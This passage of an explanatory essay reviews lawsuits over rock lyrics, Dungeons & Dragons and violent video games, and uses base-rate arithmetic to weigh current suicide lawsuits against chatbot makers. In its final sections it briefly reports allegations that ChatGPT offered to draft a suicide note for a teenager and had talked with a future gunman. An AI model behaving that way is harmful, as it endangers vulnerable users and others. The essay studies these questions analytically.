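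Because the court found no duty, it did not decide whether the suicide was a superseding cause. The state supreme court declined to review the case that October.

### Two hidden words on a Judas Priest album

In December 1985 Raymond Belknap, 18, and James Vance, 20, spent about five hours in Vance's bedroom near Reno, Nevada, drinking beer, smoking marijuana and listening to Judas Priest's 1978 album *Stained Class*, according to the University of Delaware's news service, UDaily. They then went to a churchyard and both attempted suicide. Belknap died, and Vance survived with severe injuries and died in 1988.

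Belknap's mother and Vance sued the band and CBS for product liability, treating the album as a defective product. They first had to establish that a British band could be sued in Nevada, which they did in the Nevada Supreme Court's *Priest v. Second Judicial District Court of the State of Nevada* (1988). The court expressly took no view on whether the album had any effect. Ultimate Classic Rock's *The Day Judas Priest Went on Trial for Subliminal Lyrics* reports that Belknap's family asked for $1.2 million and Vance's for $5 million. It also reports that Vance had written to Belknap's mother blaming a combination of alcohol and heavy metal, which he thought had "mesmerized" him and Belknap.

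By the time of the trial, the plaintiffs had narrowed their claim to one song, "Better by You, Better than Me". They alleged that it contained a subliminal command, meaning one that affects listeners without their noticing it. According to The Village Voice's *The Sad, Strange Tale of Judas Priest* (2020), the command was "Do it" and supposedly occurred seven times.

In *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony*, a 1996 article in Skeptical Inquirer, the psychologist Timothy Moore, who testified for the band, explained why the plaintiffs relied on hidden words. The First Amendment would have protected any words that listeners could hear on the record or read on its cover. This left the plaintiffs with the hidden command "do it", which does not specify what to do. To give "it" a meaning, they had to concede that the young men were already suicidal and argue that the command had triggered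 that disposition.

The narrow claim won the plaintiffs a trial. In 1989 Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead ruled that the First Amendment does not protect subliminal messages. He reasoned that free speech lets people exchange ideas, argue, look for the truth and make up their own minds, but listeners can do none of this with a message they don't know is there. Whitehead added that people have a right to be free of unwanted speech, and nobody can avoid a message they can't notice. Moore objects that the ruling makes sense only if subliminal messages have the power the plaintiffs attributed to them, which was the point in dispute.

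Whitehead heard the evidence in the summer of 1990. According to Moore, the plaintiffs had to prove that the words were physically on the record, that someone had put them there deliberately, that they were subliminal, and that they had contributed to the suicides.

The judge agreed with the plaintiffs on two of these points, that the sounds were there and that they were subliminal. The ruling, as quoted by Ultimate Classic Rock, classed them as subliminal because people could make them out only after someone had located, isolated and amplified them. Moore thinks this second finding was a mistake. A sound too faint for anyone to notice may also be too faint to register in the brain, in which case it can't influence the listener. To find out whether it registers, researchers would have to test listeners, for example by checking whether people who say they heard nothing can still guess better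 than chance whether the words were played. Neither side presented such a test.

The band won on intent. The judge concluded that the "Do it" was an accident, caused by a guitar chord coinciding with the singer's exhalation. Moore notes that the sound did not appear on any single one of the recording's 24 tracks, where a deliberately added voice would be expected. The band's manager said that if they had wanted to hide a command, they would have told listeners to buy seven copies. The singer, Rob Halford, showed the court how easily such accidents happen by playing other passages in which a willing listener could hear a remark about a broken chair or a request for a peppermint.

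The argument over causation was mainly between psychologists. The plaintiffs' most influential expert was Howard Shevrin, who had studied subliminal influence for more than twenty years. He argued that people can ignore a command they hear but may mistake a subliminal one for their own wish, so that it adds to any inclination they already have. If this were right, it would explain how two trivial words could matter to someone already close to suicide.

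But Shevrin had little evidence for it. When one of the band's lawyers asked what experiments supported the theory, he cited "hundreds". Told to name one, he eventually offered three or four, none of which, Moore says, showed hidden commands changing anyone's motives. Moore adds that if the theory were right, subliminal self-help tapes should work especially well, because the people who buy them already want to change in the direction of the hidden messages. Controlled studies found that the tapes did not work. Their goals were much milder than suicide, but they are a fair test of Shevrin's mechanism, since he claimed that a hidden message strengthens an inclination the listener already has.

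A school counsellor's testimony weakened the plaintiffs' case, although the judge thought it helped them. She recalled Vance telling her, in the spring after the shared attempt, that "we got a message" from the record. If Vance knew about the message, it was not subliminal, so it would have been ordinary protected speech and would have lacked the special power that Shevrin attributed to messages people don't notice. Shevrin saw the problem and suggested that the counsellor's memory might be faulty or that news reports had influenced her.

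Whitehead ruled for the band on 24 August 1990. He found that the research did not establish that subliminal stimuli "may precipitate conduct of this magnitude". The strongest evidence, he found, showed no effects on behaviour beyond "anxiety, distress or tension". He also found that other factors explained what the two had done. A clinical psychologist for the defence had described violent and punitive families, drug abuse, petty crime, failure at school and unemployment. Belknap had attempted suicide before and, shortly before his death, had given away some of his Christmas presents early.

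The first finding, about general causation, is much stronger than the second, about specific causation. A long list of other troubles does not rule out one more influence, and a small influence might matter most to someone already at high risk. But if no hidden command can push anyone that far, it hardly matters what other troubles the person had. Moore was a sceptic of subliminal influence and testified for the winning side, so his account deserves some caution. Whitehead is a better guide on this point because he had ruled for the plaintiffs on free speech and considered Shevrin one of their two most credible witnesses, yet still found the science insufficient.

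His judgment is narrower than critics of the chatbot suits might assume. Because the claim could not rest on the audible songs, cause in fact depended on whether the two young men would have acted the same way that afternoon with the same beer, marijuana and album, but without the words "Do it". The trial did not test whether five hours of the music and lyrics had made them more likely to act, although Vance had written something close to that in his letter to Belknap's mother.

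### The same song, now with a subliminal message

Michael Waller, a 16-year-old in Georgia, died by suicide in May 1986. His parents sued Osbourne in 1988, at first alleging that audible words in "Suicide Solution" had directed him to take his life. The words came from the same 28-second break that John McCollum's parents had complained about. The Wallers later amended their complaint to call the words subliminal, which gave them a chance of overcoming a First Amendment defense.

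The change also left the plaintiffs with a claim that was difficult to prove, and their own expert's report undermined it. According to *Waller v. Osbourne* (1991), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, they insisted that only the master tapes could settle the matter, and Osbourne's side handed them over. The expert, Martin Hall, who had earlier examined the song for the McCollums, reported that the words were audible but hard to make out, and therefore not subliminal. A second expert, a computer science lecturer with no background in sound engineering, slowed the song down on a computer and heard almost the same words. She called them subliminal because a listener could not decipher them. Judge Duross Fitzpatrick compared this to spotting objects in clouds, and pointed out that by her definition any song with unintelligible lyrics would contain a subliminal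 message.

Without a hidden message, the suit depended on incitement, and it failed much as the McCollums' had. Fitzpatrick found no evidence that Osbourne had directed the song at any particular person or group, or that it was both intended to produce suicides and likely to cause them imminently. The Wallers had not alleged that their son died soon after listening to it. Fitzpatrick granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no factual dispute that could change the result. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit affirmed the ruling in *Waller v. Osbourne* (1992). That October, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to revive the suit or a similar one over the death of a 17-year-old in Georgia, the Los Angeles Times reported in *POP/ROCK* (1992).

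Fitzpatrick wrote that one could make a strong argument that it was "irresponsible and callous" for a musician with many teenage fans to portray suicide as anything but tragic. He thought that, with so many other dangers facing teenagers, an addiction to such music "could be another step in a path to self destruction". He then called the matter irrelevant to his decision. His remarks are opinion rather than evidence, since he had heard almost nothing about how Michael Waller lived or died. But they show that a judge could suspect rock music of contributing to suicides and still rule for the musician.

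### Lost on the law or lost on the evidence

The Freethink essayist attributes the failure of such suits to free speech and lack of proof. Both reasons appear in these three cases, but they applied to different claims.

| Claim | Why it failed | Did the court weigh evidence of an effect on the listener? |
|---|---|---|
| McCollum: Osbourne's songs | Law: protected speech, no duty of care, no intent to cause a suicide | No |
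| Waller: audible words in "Suicide Solution" | Law: protected speech | No |
| Waller: a subliminal message in the same song | Evidence: one of the parents' experts found no such message, and the judge rejected the other's claim to have heard one | No |
| Judas Priest: audible songs | Law: protected speech, so the plaintiffs did not rely on them | No |
| Judas Priest: the hidden "Do it" | Evidence: nobody put it there on purpose, and the plaintiffs did not prove that it contributed | Yes |

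Only the last of these failures is useful evidence about causation, and it concerns a mechanism that chatbots don't use. People suing OpenAI don't need to show that a user was influenced by words he could not perceive, because the disputed words are in the chat log and the user answered them. The judgment rejecting the claim about the hidden "Do it" is good evidence that courts and the public can take an imaginary danger seriously for years, but very weak evidence about the effects of months of conversation.

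The incitement rulings bear on causation, because the test includes whether the speech was likely to produce the harm, but they do not rule out a small effect. The judges in both Osbourne cases found the harm unlikely mainly because they read the lyrics and saw no call for immediate action. They had no study of listeners before them. A song could fall far short of making suicide likely and still slightly raise the risk among a few of the many people who hear it, and the incitement test was not designed to detect an effect that small.

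The families' failure does not show that the songs contributed, either. The McCollums could establish that their son had listened to Osbourne for hours on the night he died, but a teenager who loves heavy metal is likely to have listened to it recently whatever he dies of. Nobody produced evidence that Osbourne's listeners died by suicide more often than similar teenagers who preferred other music. The court assumed that the parents' allegations were true as a step in its legal reasoning, so its assumption is not evidence that they were.

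People at the time also argued about whether the suits were a panic. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Danny Goldberg, who chaired the American Civil Liberties Union's foundation in Southern California, called the Judas Priest trial the most absurd courtroom episode "since the Salem witch trials". The evidence largely supports his view on the hidden commands. CBS had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the defence, but a spokeswoman did not expect the case to have a chilling effect on its business.

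The judges in McCollum feared that effect more than she did. They thought that if musicians had to pay whenever a troubled listener reacted badly, record companies would release only songs that could not upset anyone. In their view, a free society could not accept such a duty. Even if the parents had produced a sound study showing that "Suicide Solution" raised the risk for depressed teenagers, they would still have lost under the incitement test, because they could not show that Osbourne intended any of those teenagers to die.

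## Counting deaths among users: role-playing games and the problem of coincidence

Each lawsuit over rock lyrics concerned one or two young men. Campaigners against Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game that became popular in the same years, instead collected reports of players who had killed themselves or other people, and offered the growing total as proof that the game was dangerous. If millions of people do something, some of them will die by suicide every year even if the activity is harmless. A list of names, however long, does not separate those deaths from any that the activity caused. The same problem arises when people count suicides among chatbot users.

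### Patricia Pulling's lists

Dungeons & Dragons went on sale in the mid-1970s. Players sit around a table. One of them, the Dungeon Master, narrates an adventure, and each of the others speaks for an invented character, such as an elf or a thief. Dice help settle the fights.

Irving Pulling, a 16-year-old in Virginia, played Dungeons & Dragons in his high school's programme for gifted pupils. He died by suicide in June 1982. His parents said that a teacher who took part in the game had placed a "curse" on him, but classmates who had been present denied that there had been any curse, according to Cardwell's *The Attacks on Role-Playing Games* (1994). The parents sued the school's principal for $1 million and, in a second suit, sought $10 million from two teachers, the game's manufacturer and its inventor, Education Week's *News Updates* (1984) reports. Judge Richard Taylor dismissed both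 suits. He found that the second did not state a valid claim under Virginia law, so he never had to decide whether the game had affected the boy.

Irving's mother, Patricia Pulling, founded Bothered About Dungeons & Dragons (BADD) in 1983. In January 1985, BADD and the National Coalition on Television Violence, led by the psychiatrist Thomas Radecki, petitioned the Federal Trade Commission to require warnings on the game. Their petition listed nine cases. Cardwell, a defender of the games, points out that one entry had no name, date or place, and that another death was an accident. Three of the dead were children of BADD members, and the parents of three others said the game had nothing to do with the deaths. The commission passed the petition to the product safety regulator, which decided the connection was too weak to justify a warning.

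The campaigners' total kept growing. In 1985 they listed 37 deaths and said they knew of eight more that they had to keep confidential, which probably explains the figure of 45 in McVicar's *A boy's death, a fantasy game, divide a town* (1985). Pulling's 1989 book put the total at 125. Michael Stackpole, a game designer who also directed a sceptics' group in Phoenix, Arizona, compared successive versions of the list in *The Pulling Report* (1990). The list had grown from 37 deaths to only 39 by January 1987, although the campaigners had said reports were arriving at about five a month. Stackpole could find just eight more by 1990. If the other deaths were in Pulling's confidential files, nobody else could check them.

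The campaigners added deaths to their list on little more than a report that someone involved had played the game. Roland Cartier, aged 13, died by suicide in Putnam, Connecticut, in April 1985, and a local Christian group cited his death when it asked the school board to ban the game. *Controversial Game Retains Its Backers* (Hooper, 1985) quotes a letter from Roland's mother, who wrote that he "also played Uno, Yahtzee, Monopoly, and other games" and that no game had caused his death. According to McVicar, the state trooper who investigated agreed with her. The campaigners later added Roland to their list anyway. Neither a parent's denial nor a parent's accusation settles the cause of a suicide, but campaigners who accept the accusations and disregard the denials will have a long list whether or not the game is dangerous.

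News coverage probably made the list longer too. Of 111 wire-service stories from 1979 to 1992 that mentioned role-playing games, Cardwell classed 80 as mostly hostile and three as mostly favourable. He was not a neutral judge. Still, a reporter who had read such stories had more reason to ask whether a dead teenager played Dungeons & Dragons than to ask about a game like Monopoly.

### How many players would have died anyway

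The base rate of suicide is how often it occurs in a population whether or not the suspected cause is present. It allows anyone to estimate how many players would die if the game had no effect:

expected deaths = number of players × suicide rate

Among three million players, for example, a rate of 12 suicides per 100,000 people a year would mean 360 suicides a year. A spokesman for the manufacturer, TSR, made this argument without calculating a figure. Witt's *Fantasy Game Turns Into Deadly Reality* (1985) quotes him as saying that nearly 4 million people played and that a few of them would probably die by suicide, "but they might also play football".

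Stackpole calculated how many suicides to expect among players in *Game Hysteria and the Truth* (1989), a year before his report on Pulling. He multiplied Pulling's own figure of 4 million players by the suicide rate for Americans aged 15 to 24, which he gave as 11.7 per 100,000 in 1975 and 12.8 in 1980. The result is between 468 and 512 suicides a year. The 125 deaths on Pulling's list had accumulated over about eight years, and roughly half were murders. Her list therefore contained about 60 suicides, an eighth of the number Stackpole expected in a single year.

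Stackpole's inputs somewhat favour his conclusion. McVicar described most players as aged 12 to 24, and suicide is much rarer among the youngest of these. Infoplease's *Death Rates for Suicide, 1950-2010* gives the 1980 rate as 8.5 per 100,000 at ages 15 to 19 and 0.4 at ages 5 to 14. If half of the 4 million players had been under 15 and the rest no older than 19, the expected number of suicides would drop to about 180 a year. Even this deliberately low estimate is about three times the number the campaign had listed in eight years.

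Cardwell repeated the exercise less carefully. He expected at least 1,060 suicides a year among players, a fifth of the roughly 5,300 annual suicides among Americans aged 15 to 24, but did not explain why he used that fraction. He may have been thinking of the 7.5 million people who played at least once a month, though that figure included players in Europe, Australia and Brazil. He also called 64 a quarter of the campaign's latest total of 128 cases, when it is half. These errors don't make the campaign's list convincing, since 64 suicides in fourteen years is far below any plausible expectation.

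### The opposite mistake

Some of the game's defenders also argued that it protected its players. Retroist's *Dungeons & Dragons Saves Lives* reproduces a 1985 letter from a game artist who used figures from the television programme *60 Minutes*. According to those figures, 3 million of America's 40 million teenagers played the game, but only 12 of the 5,000 teenagers who killed themselves the previous year were players. The artist calculated that the suicide rate was 96 percent lower among players than among other teenagers.

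The calculation fails because 12 was only the number of cases that campaigners or journalists had heard about. If the game had no effect, about 375 of the 5,000 would have been players, and nobody had asked most of the families about the game. The 12 cases were therefore a minimum, and the true rate among players could have been below average, average or well above it. Stackpole made the same mistake when he wrote that the statistics suggested "quite the opposite" of a danger. Cardwell wrote that they pointed to a protective effect, but immediately added that gaming neither causes suicides nor prevents them.

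Stackpole had better evidence from a study of more than 700 adolescents who had attempted suicide. He reported no case in which a role-playing game was identified as a reason. If players were as common in this group as among teenagers generally, the group would have included about 50 of them, so the result is some evidence against a strong and obvious effect. It is weaker evidence against an effect that neither the adolescents nor their doctors recognised.

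Hooper describes a survey that could not have detected even a large effect. A group for parents of gifted children, which supported the game, asked its 3,900 members about it. About 3,200 replied, and none reported a problem. If each had one child, and those children had an annual suicide rate of 12 per 100,000, there would be about one suicide every two or three years. Even if the game had doubled the risk, the survey might easily have found nothing. According to a National Academies Press volume, suicide is so rare that only the largest studies can measure it directly.

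### *Watters v. TSR*

Sheila Watters sued TSR after her son, Johnny Burnett, died by suicide in Kentucky in September 1987. She alleged that he had become so absorbed in the game that he lost touch with reality and lost control of his own will. She accused TSR of negligence for distributing the game to "mentally fragile persons" and failing to warn them what it might do.

A federal trial judge ruled for TSR in 1989 without considering whether the game had caused the death. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Chief Judge Johnstone held that the First Amendment protected the game's books. He said the harm had come after five years of play, which in his view ruled out incitement, because incitement requires an imminent danger. He thought more speech could have prevented such a slow harm. Awkwardly, his reasoning makes a publisher safer from a lawsuit the more slowly its work harms someone. Families who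 describe months of chatbot conversations could face the same objection if a court treats the replies as protected speech.

In *Watters v. TSR, Inc*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the result, but Judge Nelson (1990) avoided the constitutional question and applied Kentucky's negligence law instead. He reasoned that TSR could keep the game from every fragile person only by not selling it at all, and that Kentucky courts would never let a jury find it negligent merely to sell a parlour game. A manufacturer must warn of dangers it knows about, but Watters had no evidence that TSR knew of any. She offered only one sentence, which said she had since read about the game's "dangerous propensities" in the Paducah Sun and other publications. Some of that coverage may well have come from the campaign, which itself relied on a list as evidence.

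Watters also could not avoid proving fault by treating the game as a defective product. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for the harm a dangerous product does, even if the manufacturer was careful. Nelson could find no court that had extended this rule to "words or pictures". The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025) compares such rulings with Judge Conway's decision in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, such as a failure to keep out underage users, but not for claims about the content of its conversations. This distinction would have been little use to Watters, because the game consisted almost entirely of ideas and rules.

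Nelson also considered the suicide a superseding cause. TSR did not have custody of Johnny, and Watters had no evidence that he was delirious or acting on an irresistible impulse. Nelson thought the record suggested otherwise, since Johnny went to school regularly, looked after a paper route and had never caused his mother any problems. The judge also wrote that "we have no way of knowing" whether Johnny would have lived if he had never played. The same difficulty arises with any single death among millions of users, because even if a game did cause some extra suicides, an investigator could not identify them merely by finding out which of the dead had played.

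Nelson's argument is weaker where he wrote that if Johnny's own mother could not foresee the suicide, there was no reason to suppose that TSR could. But a company with millions of customers may know that many of them are in danger without knowing which ones will die. Watters had no evidence that TSR had such information, but OpenAI has published some about its own users.

### The same sum for chatbots

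In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI can hardly claim, after publishing this estimate, that it could not foresee suicidal people using its product.

The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal. People who were already planning suicide may have told ChatGPT about it, as others might tell a friend or search online. Such conversations are also so rare that small errors in detecting them matter. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the other users, they would account for 800,000 of the people counted, or two-thirds of the total. A method that looks for explicit signs will also miss people who hide their intentions.

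If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, about 72,000 of its 800 million weekly users would be expected to kill themselves each year, based on the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier figure of 700 million users, which would mean 63,000 deaths. Both estimates are imprecise because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and nationality, and more people use it over a year than in any one week. But the expected number is certainly in the tens of thousands.

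The number falls sharply if we count only people who use a chatbot in the way the lawsuits describe. Dohnány and colleagues report estimates that 2 to 24 percent of use is for companionship or emotional support. The table applies those percentages to ChatGPT's users as a rough guide.

| Who counts as a user | Number of people | Expected suicides a year with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week | 800 million | 72,000 |
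| Companionship users, high estimate (24 percent) | 192 million | About 17,300 |
| Companionship users, low estimate (2 percent) | 16 million | About 1,400 |

Even the lowest figure is far higher than the number of deaths in the lawsuits. The coordinated cases against OpenAI had reached 33 by December 2026, and not all of them concern a suicide. Among so many users, 33 cases do not show that ChatGPT raises the risk, but concluding from them that the risk is low would repeat the game artist's mistake. A family is likely to sue only if it finds the chat log, blames the chatbot and can get a lawyer, and nobody knows how many bereaved families do all three.

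The coincidence is even easier to see with American teenagers. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey that found 72 percent of them had used an AI companion, and 52 percent did so more than a few times a month. If companions had no effect on suicide, and teenagers at risk used them no more than others did, about 72 of every 100 teenagers who died by suicide would still have used one at some point, and about 52 would have used one regularly. Reporters who looked into these deaths would find that most of the teenagers had used a companion chatbot.

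A share well above 72 percent would be more interesting. If 80 of every 100 teenagers who died by suicide had used a companion, the suicide rate among users would be about 1.6 times the rate among non-users. (Users make up 72 percent of teenagers, so the ratio is 80/72 divided by 20/28.) But unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion, so even this difference would not prove that the chatbots were responsible.

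A chat log that mentions suicide is more specific evidence than the presence of an app, but many such logs would also exist by coincidence. If one in ten of the 72,000 people had written to ChatGPT about suicide shortly before they died, there would be 7,200 such logs a year even if ChatGPT had caused none of the deaths. One in ten is an illustrative figure, as no one has published the true proportion.

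### Increases too small to see

Given this arithmetic, a list of deaths cannot show that a product is dangerous, but the arithmetic does not show that the product is safe either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1 percent, it would cause 720 extra deaths a year. These would be hard to detect because they would be spread across many countries among 72,000 other suicides, and death certificates do not routinely record whether someone used a chatbot.

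National statistics would not reveal the increase either, because suicide rates vary by more than this for other reasons. According to the US public health agency CDC's *Death rates for suicide, by sex, race, Hispanic origin, and age*, the national rate rose from 14.5 per 100,000 in 2017 to 14.8 in 2018, a 2 percent rise before ChatGPT existed. If chatbots had caused a further 1 percent rise, nobody could have distinguished the two by looking at the total.

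An effect on Dungeons & Dragons players would have been just as hard to see. According to CDC's *Suicide Among Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults*, 67,369 Americans under 25 died by suicide between 1980 and 1992, or about 5,200 a year. If the game had raised players' risk by 10 percent, Stackpole's figures imply about 50 extra deaths a year, or 1 percent of the annual total. His calculation could not rule out such an effect, although the evidence against the game was very poor and there was never good reason to believe it had one.

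A small average can also hide a larger effect on a few people. If a tenth of the 72,000 deaths were among people a chatbot could influence, a 10 percent increase in those people's risk would account for the same 720 deaths. If the chatbot also prevented 720 suicides by persuading other users to seek help, the total would not change.

Counting cases is more useful when the expected number is close to zero. If a companion app has 50,000 users and their suicide rate is 12 per 100,000 a year, six suicides a year would be expected. If investigators confirmed 20, chance would be a poor explanation, and they would have to consider whether the app attracted people already at high risk or made users' condition worse. The expected number among ChatGPT users is so large that 20 confirmed suicides, or even 2,000, would not be surprising in themselves.

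A base rate helps to judge how much it means that someone who died had used a chatbot, but it can't show whether a particular reply did harm. The details of a case may still be evidence of that. The Raines' claim rests on more than their son's use of ChatGPT, since they also allege that it offered to draft a suicide note for him. Judging whether the alleged offer contributed to his death requires examining the conversation and his state of mind.

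## Violent games: the court rulings and the research behind them

The suits over rock songs and Dungeons & Dragons concerned young people who had harmed themselves. After several killings by teenagers in the late 1990s, victims' families sued the makers of violent video games over what players had done to others, and they also lost. Psychologists had been testing violent games in experiments and surveys for years, so there is far more evidence about the games' effects than about the effects of Ozzy Osbourne's songs.

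### The Paducah shooting and *James v. Meow Media*

On 1 December 1997, Michael Carneal, a 14-year-old at Heath High School in Paducah, Kentucky, shot eight fellow students in the school lobby, killing Jessica James, Kayce Steger and Nicole Hadley. Investigators learned that Carneal regularly played *Doom*, *Quake* and similar games, and had visited pornographic websites. He also owned a tape of *The Basketball Diaries*, a film in which a pupil dreams of killing his teacher and classmates. The girls' parents sued the companies behind the games, the film and the websites. They alleged that regular exposure to this material had desensitized Carneal to violence, and that he would not have killed anyone without it.

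A trial judge dismissed the suit, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002). The same appeals court had ruled against Sheila Watters in the Dungeons & Dragons case 12 years earlier. As in the McCollum case, the judges ruled on the parents' allegations alone.

The negligence claim depended on whether the companies owed a duty of care. In Kentucky, everyone owes everyone else ordinary care to prevent foreseeable injury, so the parents had to show that the companies could have foreseen the killings. Judge Boggs found little guidance on how likely a harm must be to count as foreseeable. Kentucky's courts had held that a bar serving a drunk customer should foresee a car crash but not a shooting, without explaining how they distinguished the two. He decided that Carneal's reaction was "too idiosyncratic" for the companies to anticipate, because at most a handful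 of the millions of people who shoot characters on a screen go on to shoot people in a classroom.

Boggs admitted that this looked like little more than an assertion. Mental health experts could plausibly explain how a violent game might affect an unstable and impressionable boy, and he thought it "not utter craziness" to predict that someone like Carneal existed. He therefore relied on two policy reasons. People can normally assume that others will not commit crimes, since the threat of punishment deters most of them. The law also holds the murderer and his accomplices responsible for a murder, and making a game company pay would imply that Carneal was not entirely to blame.

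The exceptions to this rule matter more for chatbots than the rule does. Someone who takes a person into custody may have to protect that person from attack. Some states require members of certain professions to act when they learn that someone intends to harm a particular victim. Courts have also held people liable for giving guns or blasting caps to young children, or for giving someone older the means to commit a crime when his plans were clear.

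Boggs decided that the games had not been "psychological tools" of this last kind. No court had treated ideas and images as the tools of a crime. And in every case he could find, the defendant had known that a particular person was inclined to misuse what the defendant supplied, but the makers of *Doom* did not know that Carneal existed. A company whose chatbot has talked with a future gunman, as ChatGPT allegedly did before the shooting at Florida State University, can't make that argument so easily. It could still reply that no employee had read the conversation.

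The parents also argued that the games were defective products, a claim that would not have required them to prove carelessness. They said that cartridges and cassettes are tangible objects, and that web pages reach a computer as electrical pulses, which mattered because a court had already classed electricity as a product. Boggs accepted that if a video cassette exploded and injured someone, its maker would be liable for a defective product. But the parents were complaining about what Carneal had seen on the screen, and Boggs followed the Watters decision in holding that words and images are not products. Families suing chatbot makers try to avoid this problem by blaming features of the chatbots' design.

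Boggs did not rule on the First Amendment, but he indicated that the parents would probably have lost on that ground too. The companies had not intended any violence, and the parents' theory was that the games had weakened Carneal's moral discomfort over years. Boggs called this a "glacial process of personality development", far too slow to count as imminent under the incitement test. He also objected to letting juries decide how companies should keep violent games from children. A jury that finds a company negligent does not have to say which precaution the company should have taken, so a higher court cannot check whether the burden on speech is narrow enough. He thought legislatures and regulators should deal with the problem first.

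### Columbine and *Mortal Kombat*

Two trial courts dismissed similar suits in March 2002. One came from the widow and stepchildren of William Sanders, a teacher murdered at Columbine High School in 1999. They alleged that violent games had made killing attractive to the two gunmen and had trained them to shoot. In *Sanders v. Acclaim Entertainment, Inc.* (2002), Chief Judge Babcock of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado ruled for the game and film companies on every point. He held that the companies owed the victims no duty of care, that the gunmen's crimes were a superseding cause, that ideas are not products, and that the First Amendment protected the games. He accepted that the companies might have guessed a game could set off some disturbed player, but held that a speculative possibility creates no duty.

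Andrea Wilson sued the maker of the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* after a friend killed her 13-year-old son, Noah, in 1997. She alleged that the friend was addicted to the game and believed he was one of its characters. She mainly argued that a player controls the violence, whereas a film's audience only watches it. In *Wilson v. Midway Games, Incorporated*, Judge Arterton of the federal district court in Connecticut replied that this control made the game more expressive and, if anything, strengthened its claim to free-speech protection. She dismissed the suit on other grounds but refused to reject it for lack of duty or causation without a fuller record of the facts. In a footnote, she called the scientific literature "somewhat equivocal".

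None of these three courts heard evidence on whether a game had contributed to a killing, so their rulings, like the Osbourne rulings, are of little use in judging cause in fact. Judges first examined the research closely when states and cities tried to restrict the games by law.

### California's law and the Supreme Court

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18 and required an "18" label on the box. The law covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, but only if the game also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offended community standards of what is suitable for them, and lacked serious value for them. Shops faced fines of up to $1,000, but parents could still buy the games for their children.

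The games industry sued before the law could take effect, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011). Justice Scalia wrote for five of the seven. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, California had to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The state had to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It asked the justices to defer to its legislature's prediction, which was based on conflicting studies. Scalia refused, because under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty and "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

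Scalia also found fault with the studies California relied on, which came mainly from the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. He wrote that nearly all the research showed only correlation and that the effects it measured were minuscule. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". In others, children felt more aggressive or made louder noises for a few minutes afterwards.

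Anderson's own testimony in an earlier lawsuit further damaged the state's case. He had said that violent games had about the same effect on children as violent television, and agreed that researchers found the same effects after children watched Bugs Bunny, played the family game *Sonic the Hedgehog* or looked at a picture of a gun. Scalia used this to show that the law made little sense, since California had no plans to restrict cartoons. The testimony is also direct evidence about whether violent games have a distinctive causal role, because by his account they had hardly any effect, on these measures, beyond what the same child would have met through something else.

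Scalia wrote in a footnote that the games might present a real problem, and that perhaps none of the justices would let their own children play them, but that government may not solve every problem by restricting speech. *Brown* therefore shows that the evidence fell short of an exceptionally high standard, not that the games were harmless. A law review article, *Social Science, Media Effects & The Supreme Court*, suggests that the majority set the standard "perhaps too high". A family suing for damages faces a lower standard of proof on causation, but must still address the weaknesses Scalia found in the research.

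### Alito on interactivity and Breyer on evidence

California had argued that games are especially dangerous because they are interactive. Scalia answered that children had been choosing the outcome of choose-your-own-adventure books since 1969, and that all good literature draws its readers in. Justice Alito also voted against the law, but only because he thought its definition of a violent game was too vague. He thought Scalia had dismissed California's argument much too quickly. He noted that even the game developers' association, which supported the industry, called games "far more concretely interactive" than books. He asked his colleagues to compare someone reading about the axe murder in *Crime and Punishment* with a player who decides to commit it, swings the axe and hears the victim cry out.

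Alito warned judges not to assume that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one. That is good advice for anyone who would treat a chatbot like a recording. But his comparison shows only that two experiences differ, not that they affect behaviour differently. He offered his argument as grounds for suspicion and said he was unsure of the answer.

Justice Breyer would have upheld the law. He reasoned that games teach well because they make players practise and reward them for success, which is why the armed forces use them in training. He cited surveys, laboratory experiments, studies that had followed children over time, and a 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which Anderson and colleagues called violent games a causal risk factor for long-term harm. Breyer admitted he lacked the expertise to say which scientists were right. He would have deferred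 to the legislature and to professional bodies such as the American Psychological Association, which had declared in 2005 that violent games increase aggressive behaviour.

Breyer's dissent ends with two lists of journal articles, one of articles supporting the claim of harm and one of the rest. If journals are more likely to publish positive results, such lists are a poor guide to the truth because they will omit many studies that found no effect. In *Do Violent Video Games Harm Children*, Sacks, Bushman and Anderson (2011) compared the scientific experts who had supported each side in the case. Expertise matters, but Bushman and Anderson had produced much of the disputed research, and counting experts does not show whether their measurements were sound.

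### What the laboratory tests measured

Psychologists cannot ethically let volunteers assault one another, so they use substitutes for real violence. In one common test, a volunteer plays either a violent or a non-violent game and then competes against an unseen opponent to press a button first. Before each round, the volunteer sets the volume and length of a noise blast that the loser will hear. Researchers treat a louder or longer blast as more aggressive.

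Researchers using this design assign the games at random, so they can rule out the possibility that aggressive people simply prefer violent games. But the noise blast is a weak measure of violence. The volunteer is following the rules of a contest, with the experimenter's permission, against someone who can do the same in return. Someone who chooses a loud blast may be competitive, bored or curious, and that choice is very different from hitting a classmate. Researchers who test chatbots have a similar problem when they use a questionnaire about mood to learn about suicide.

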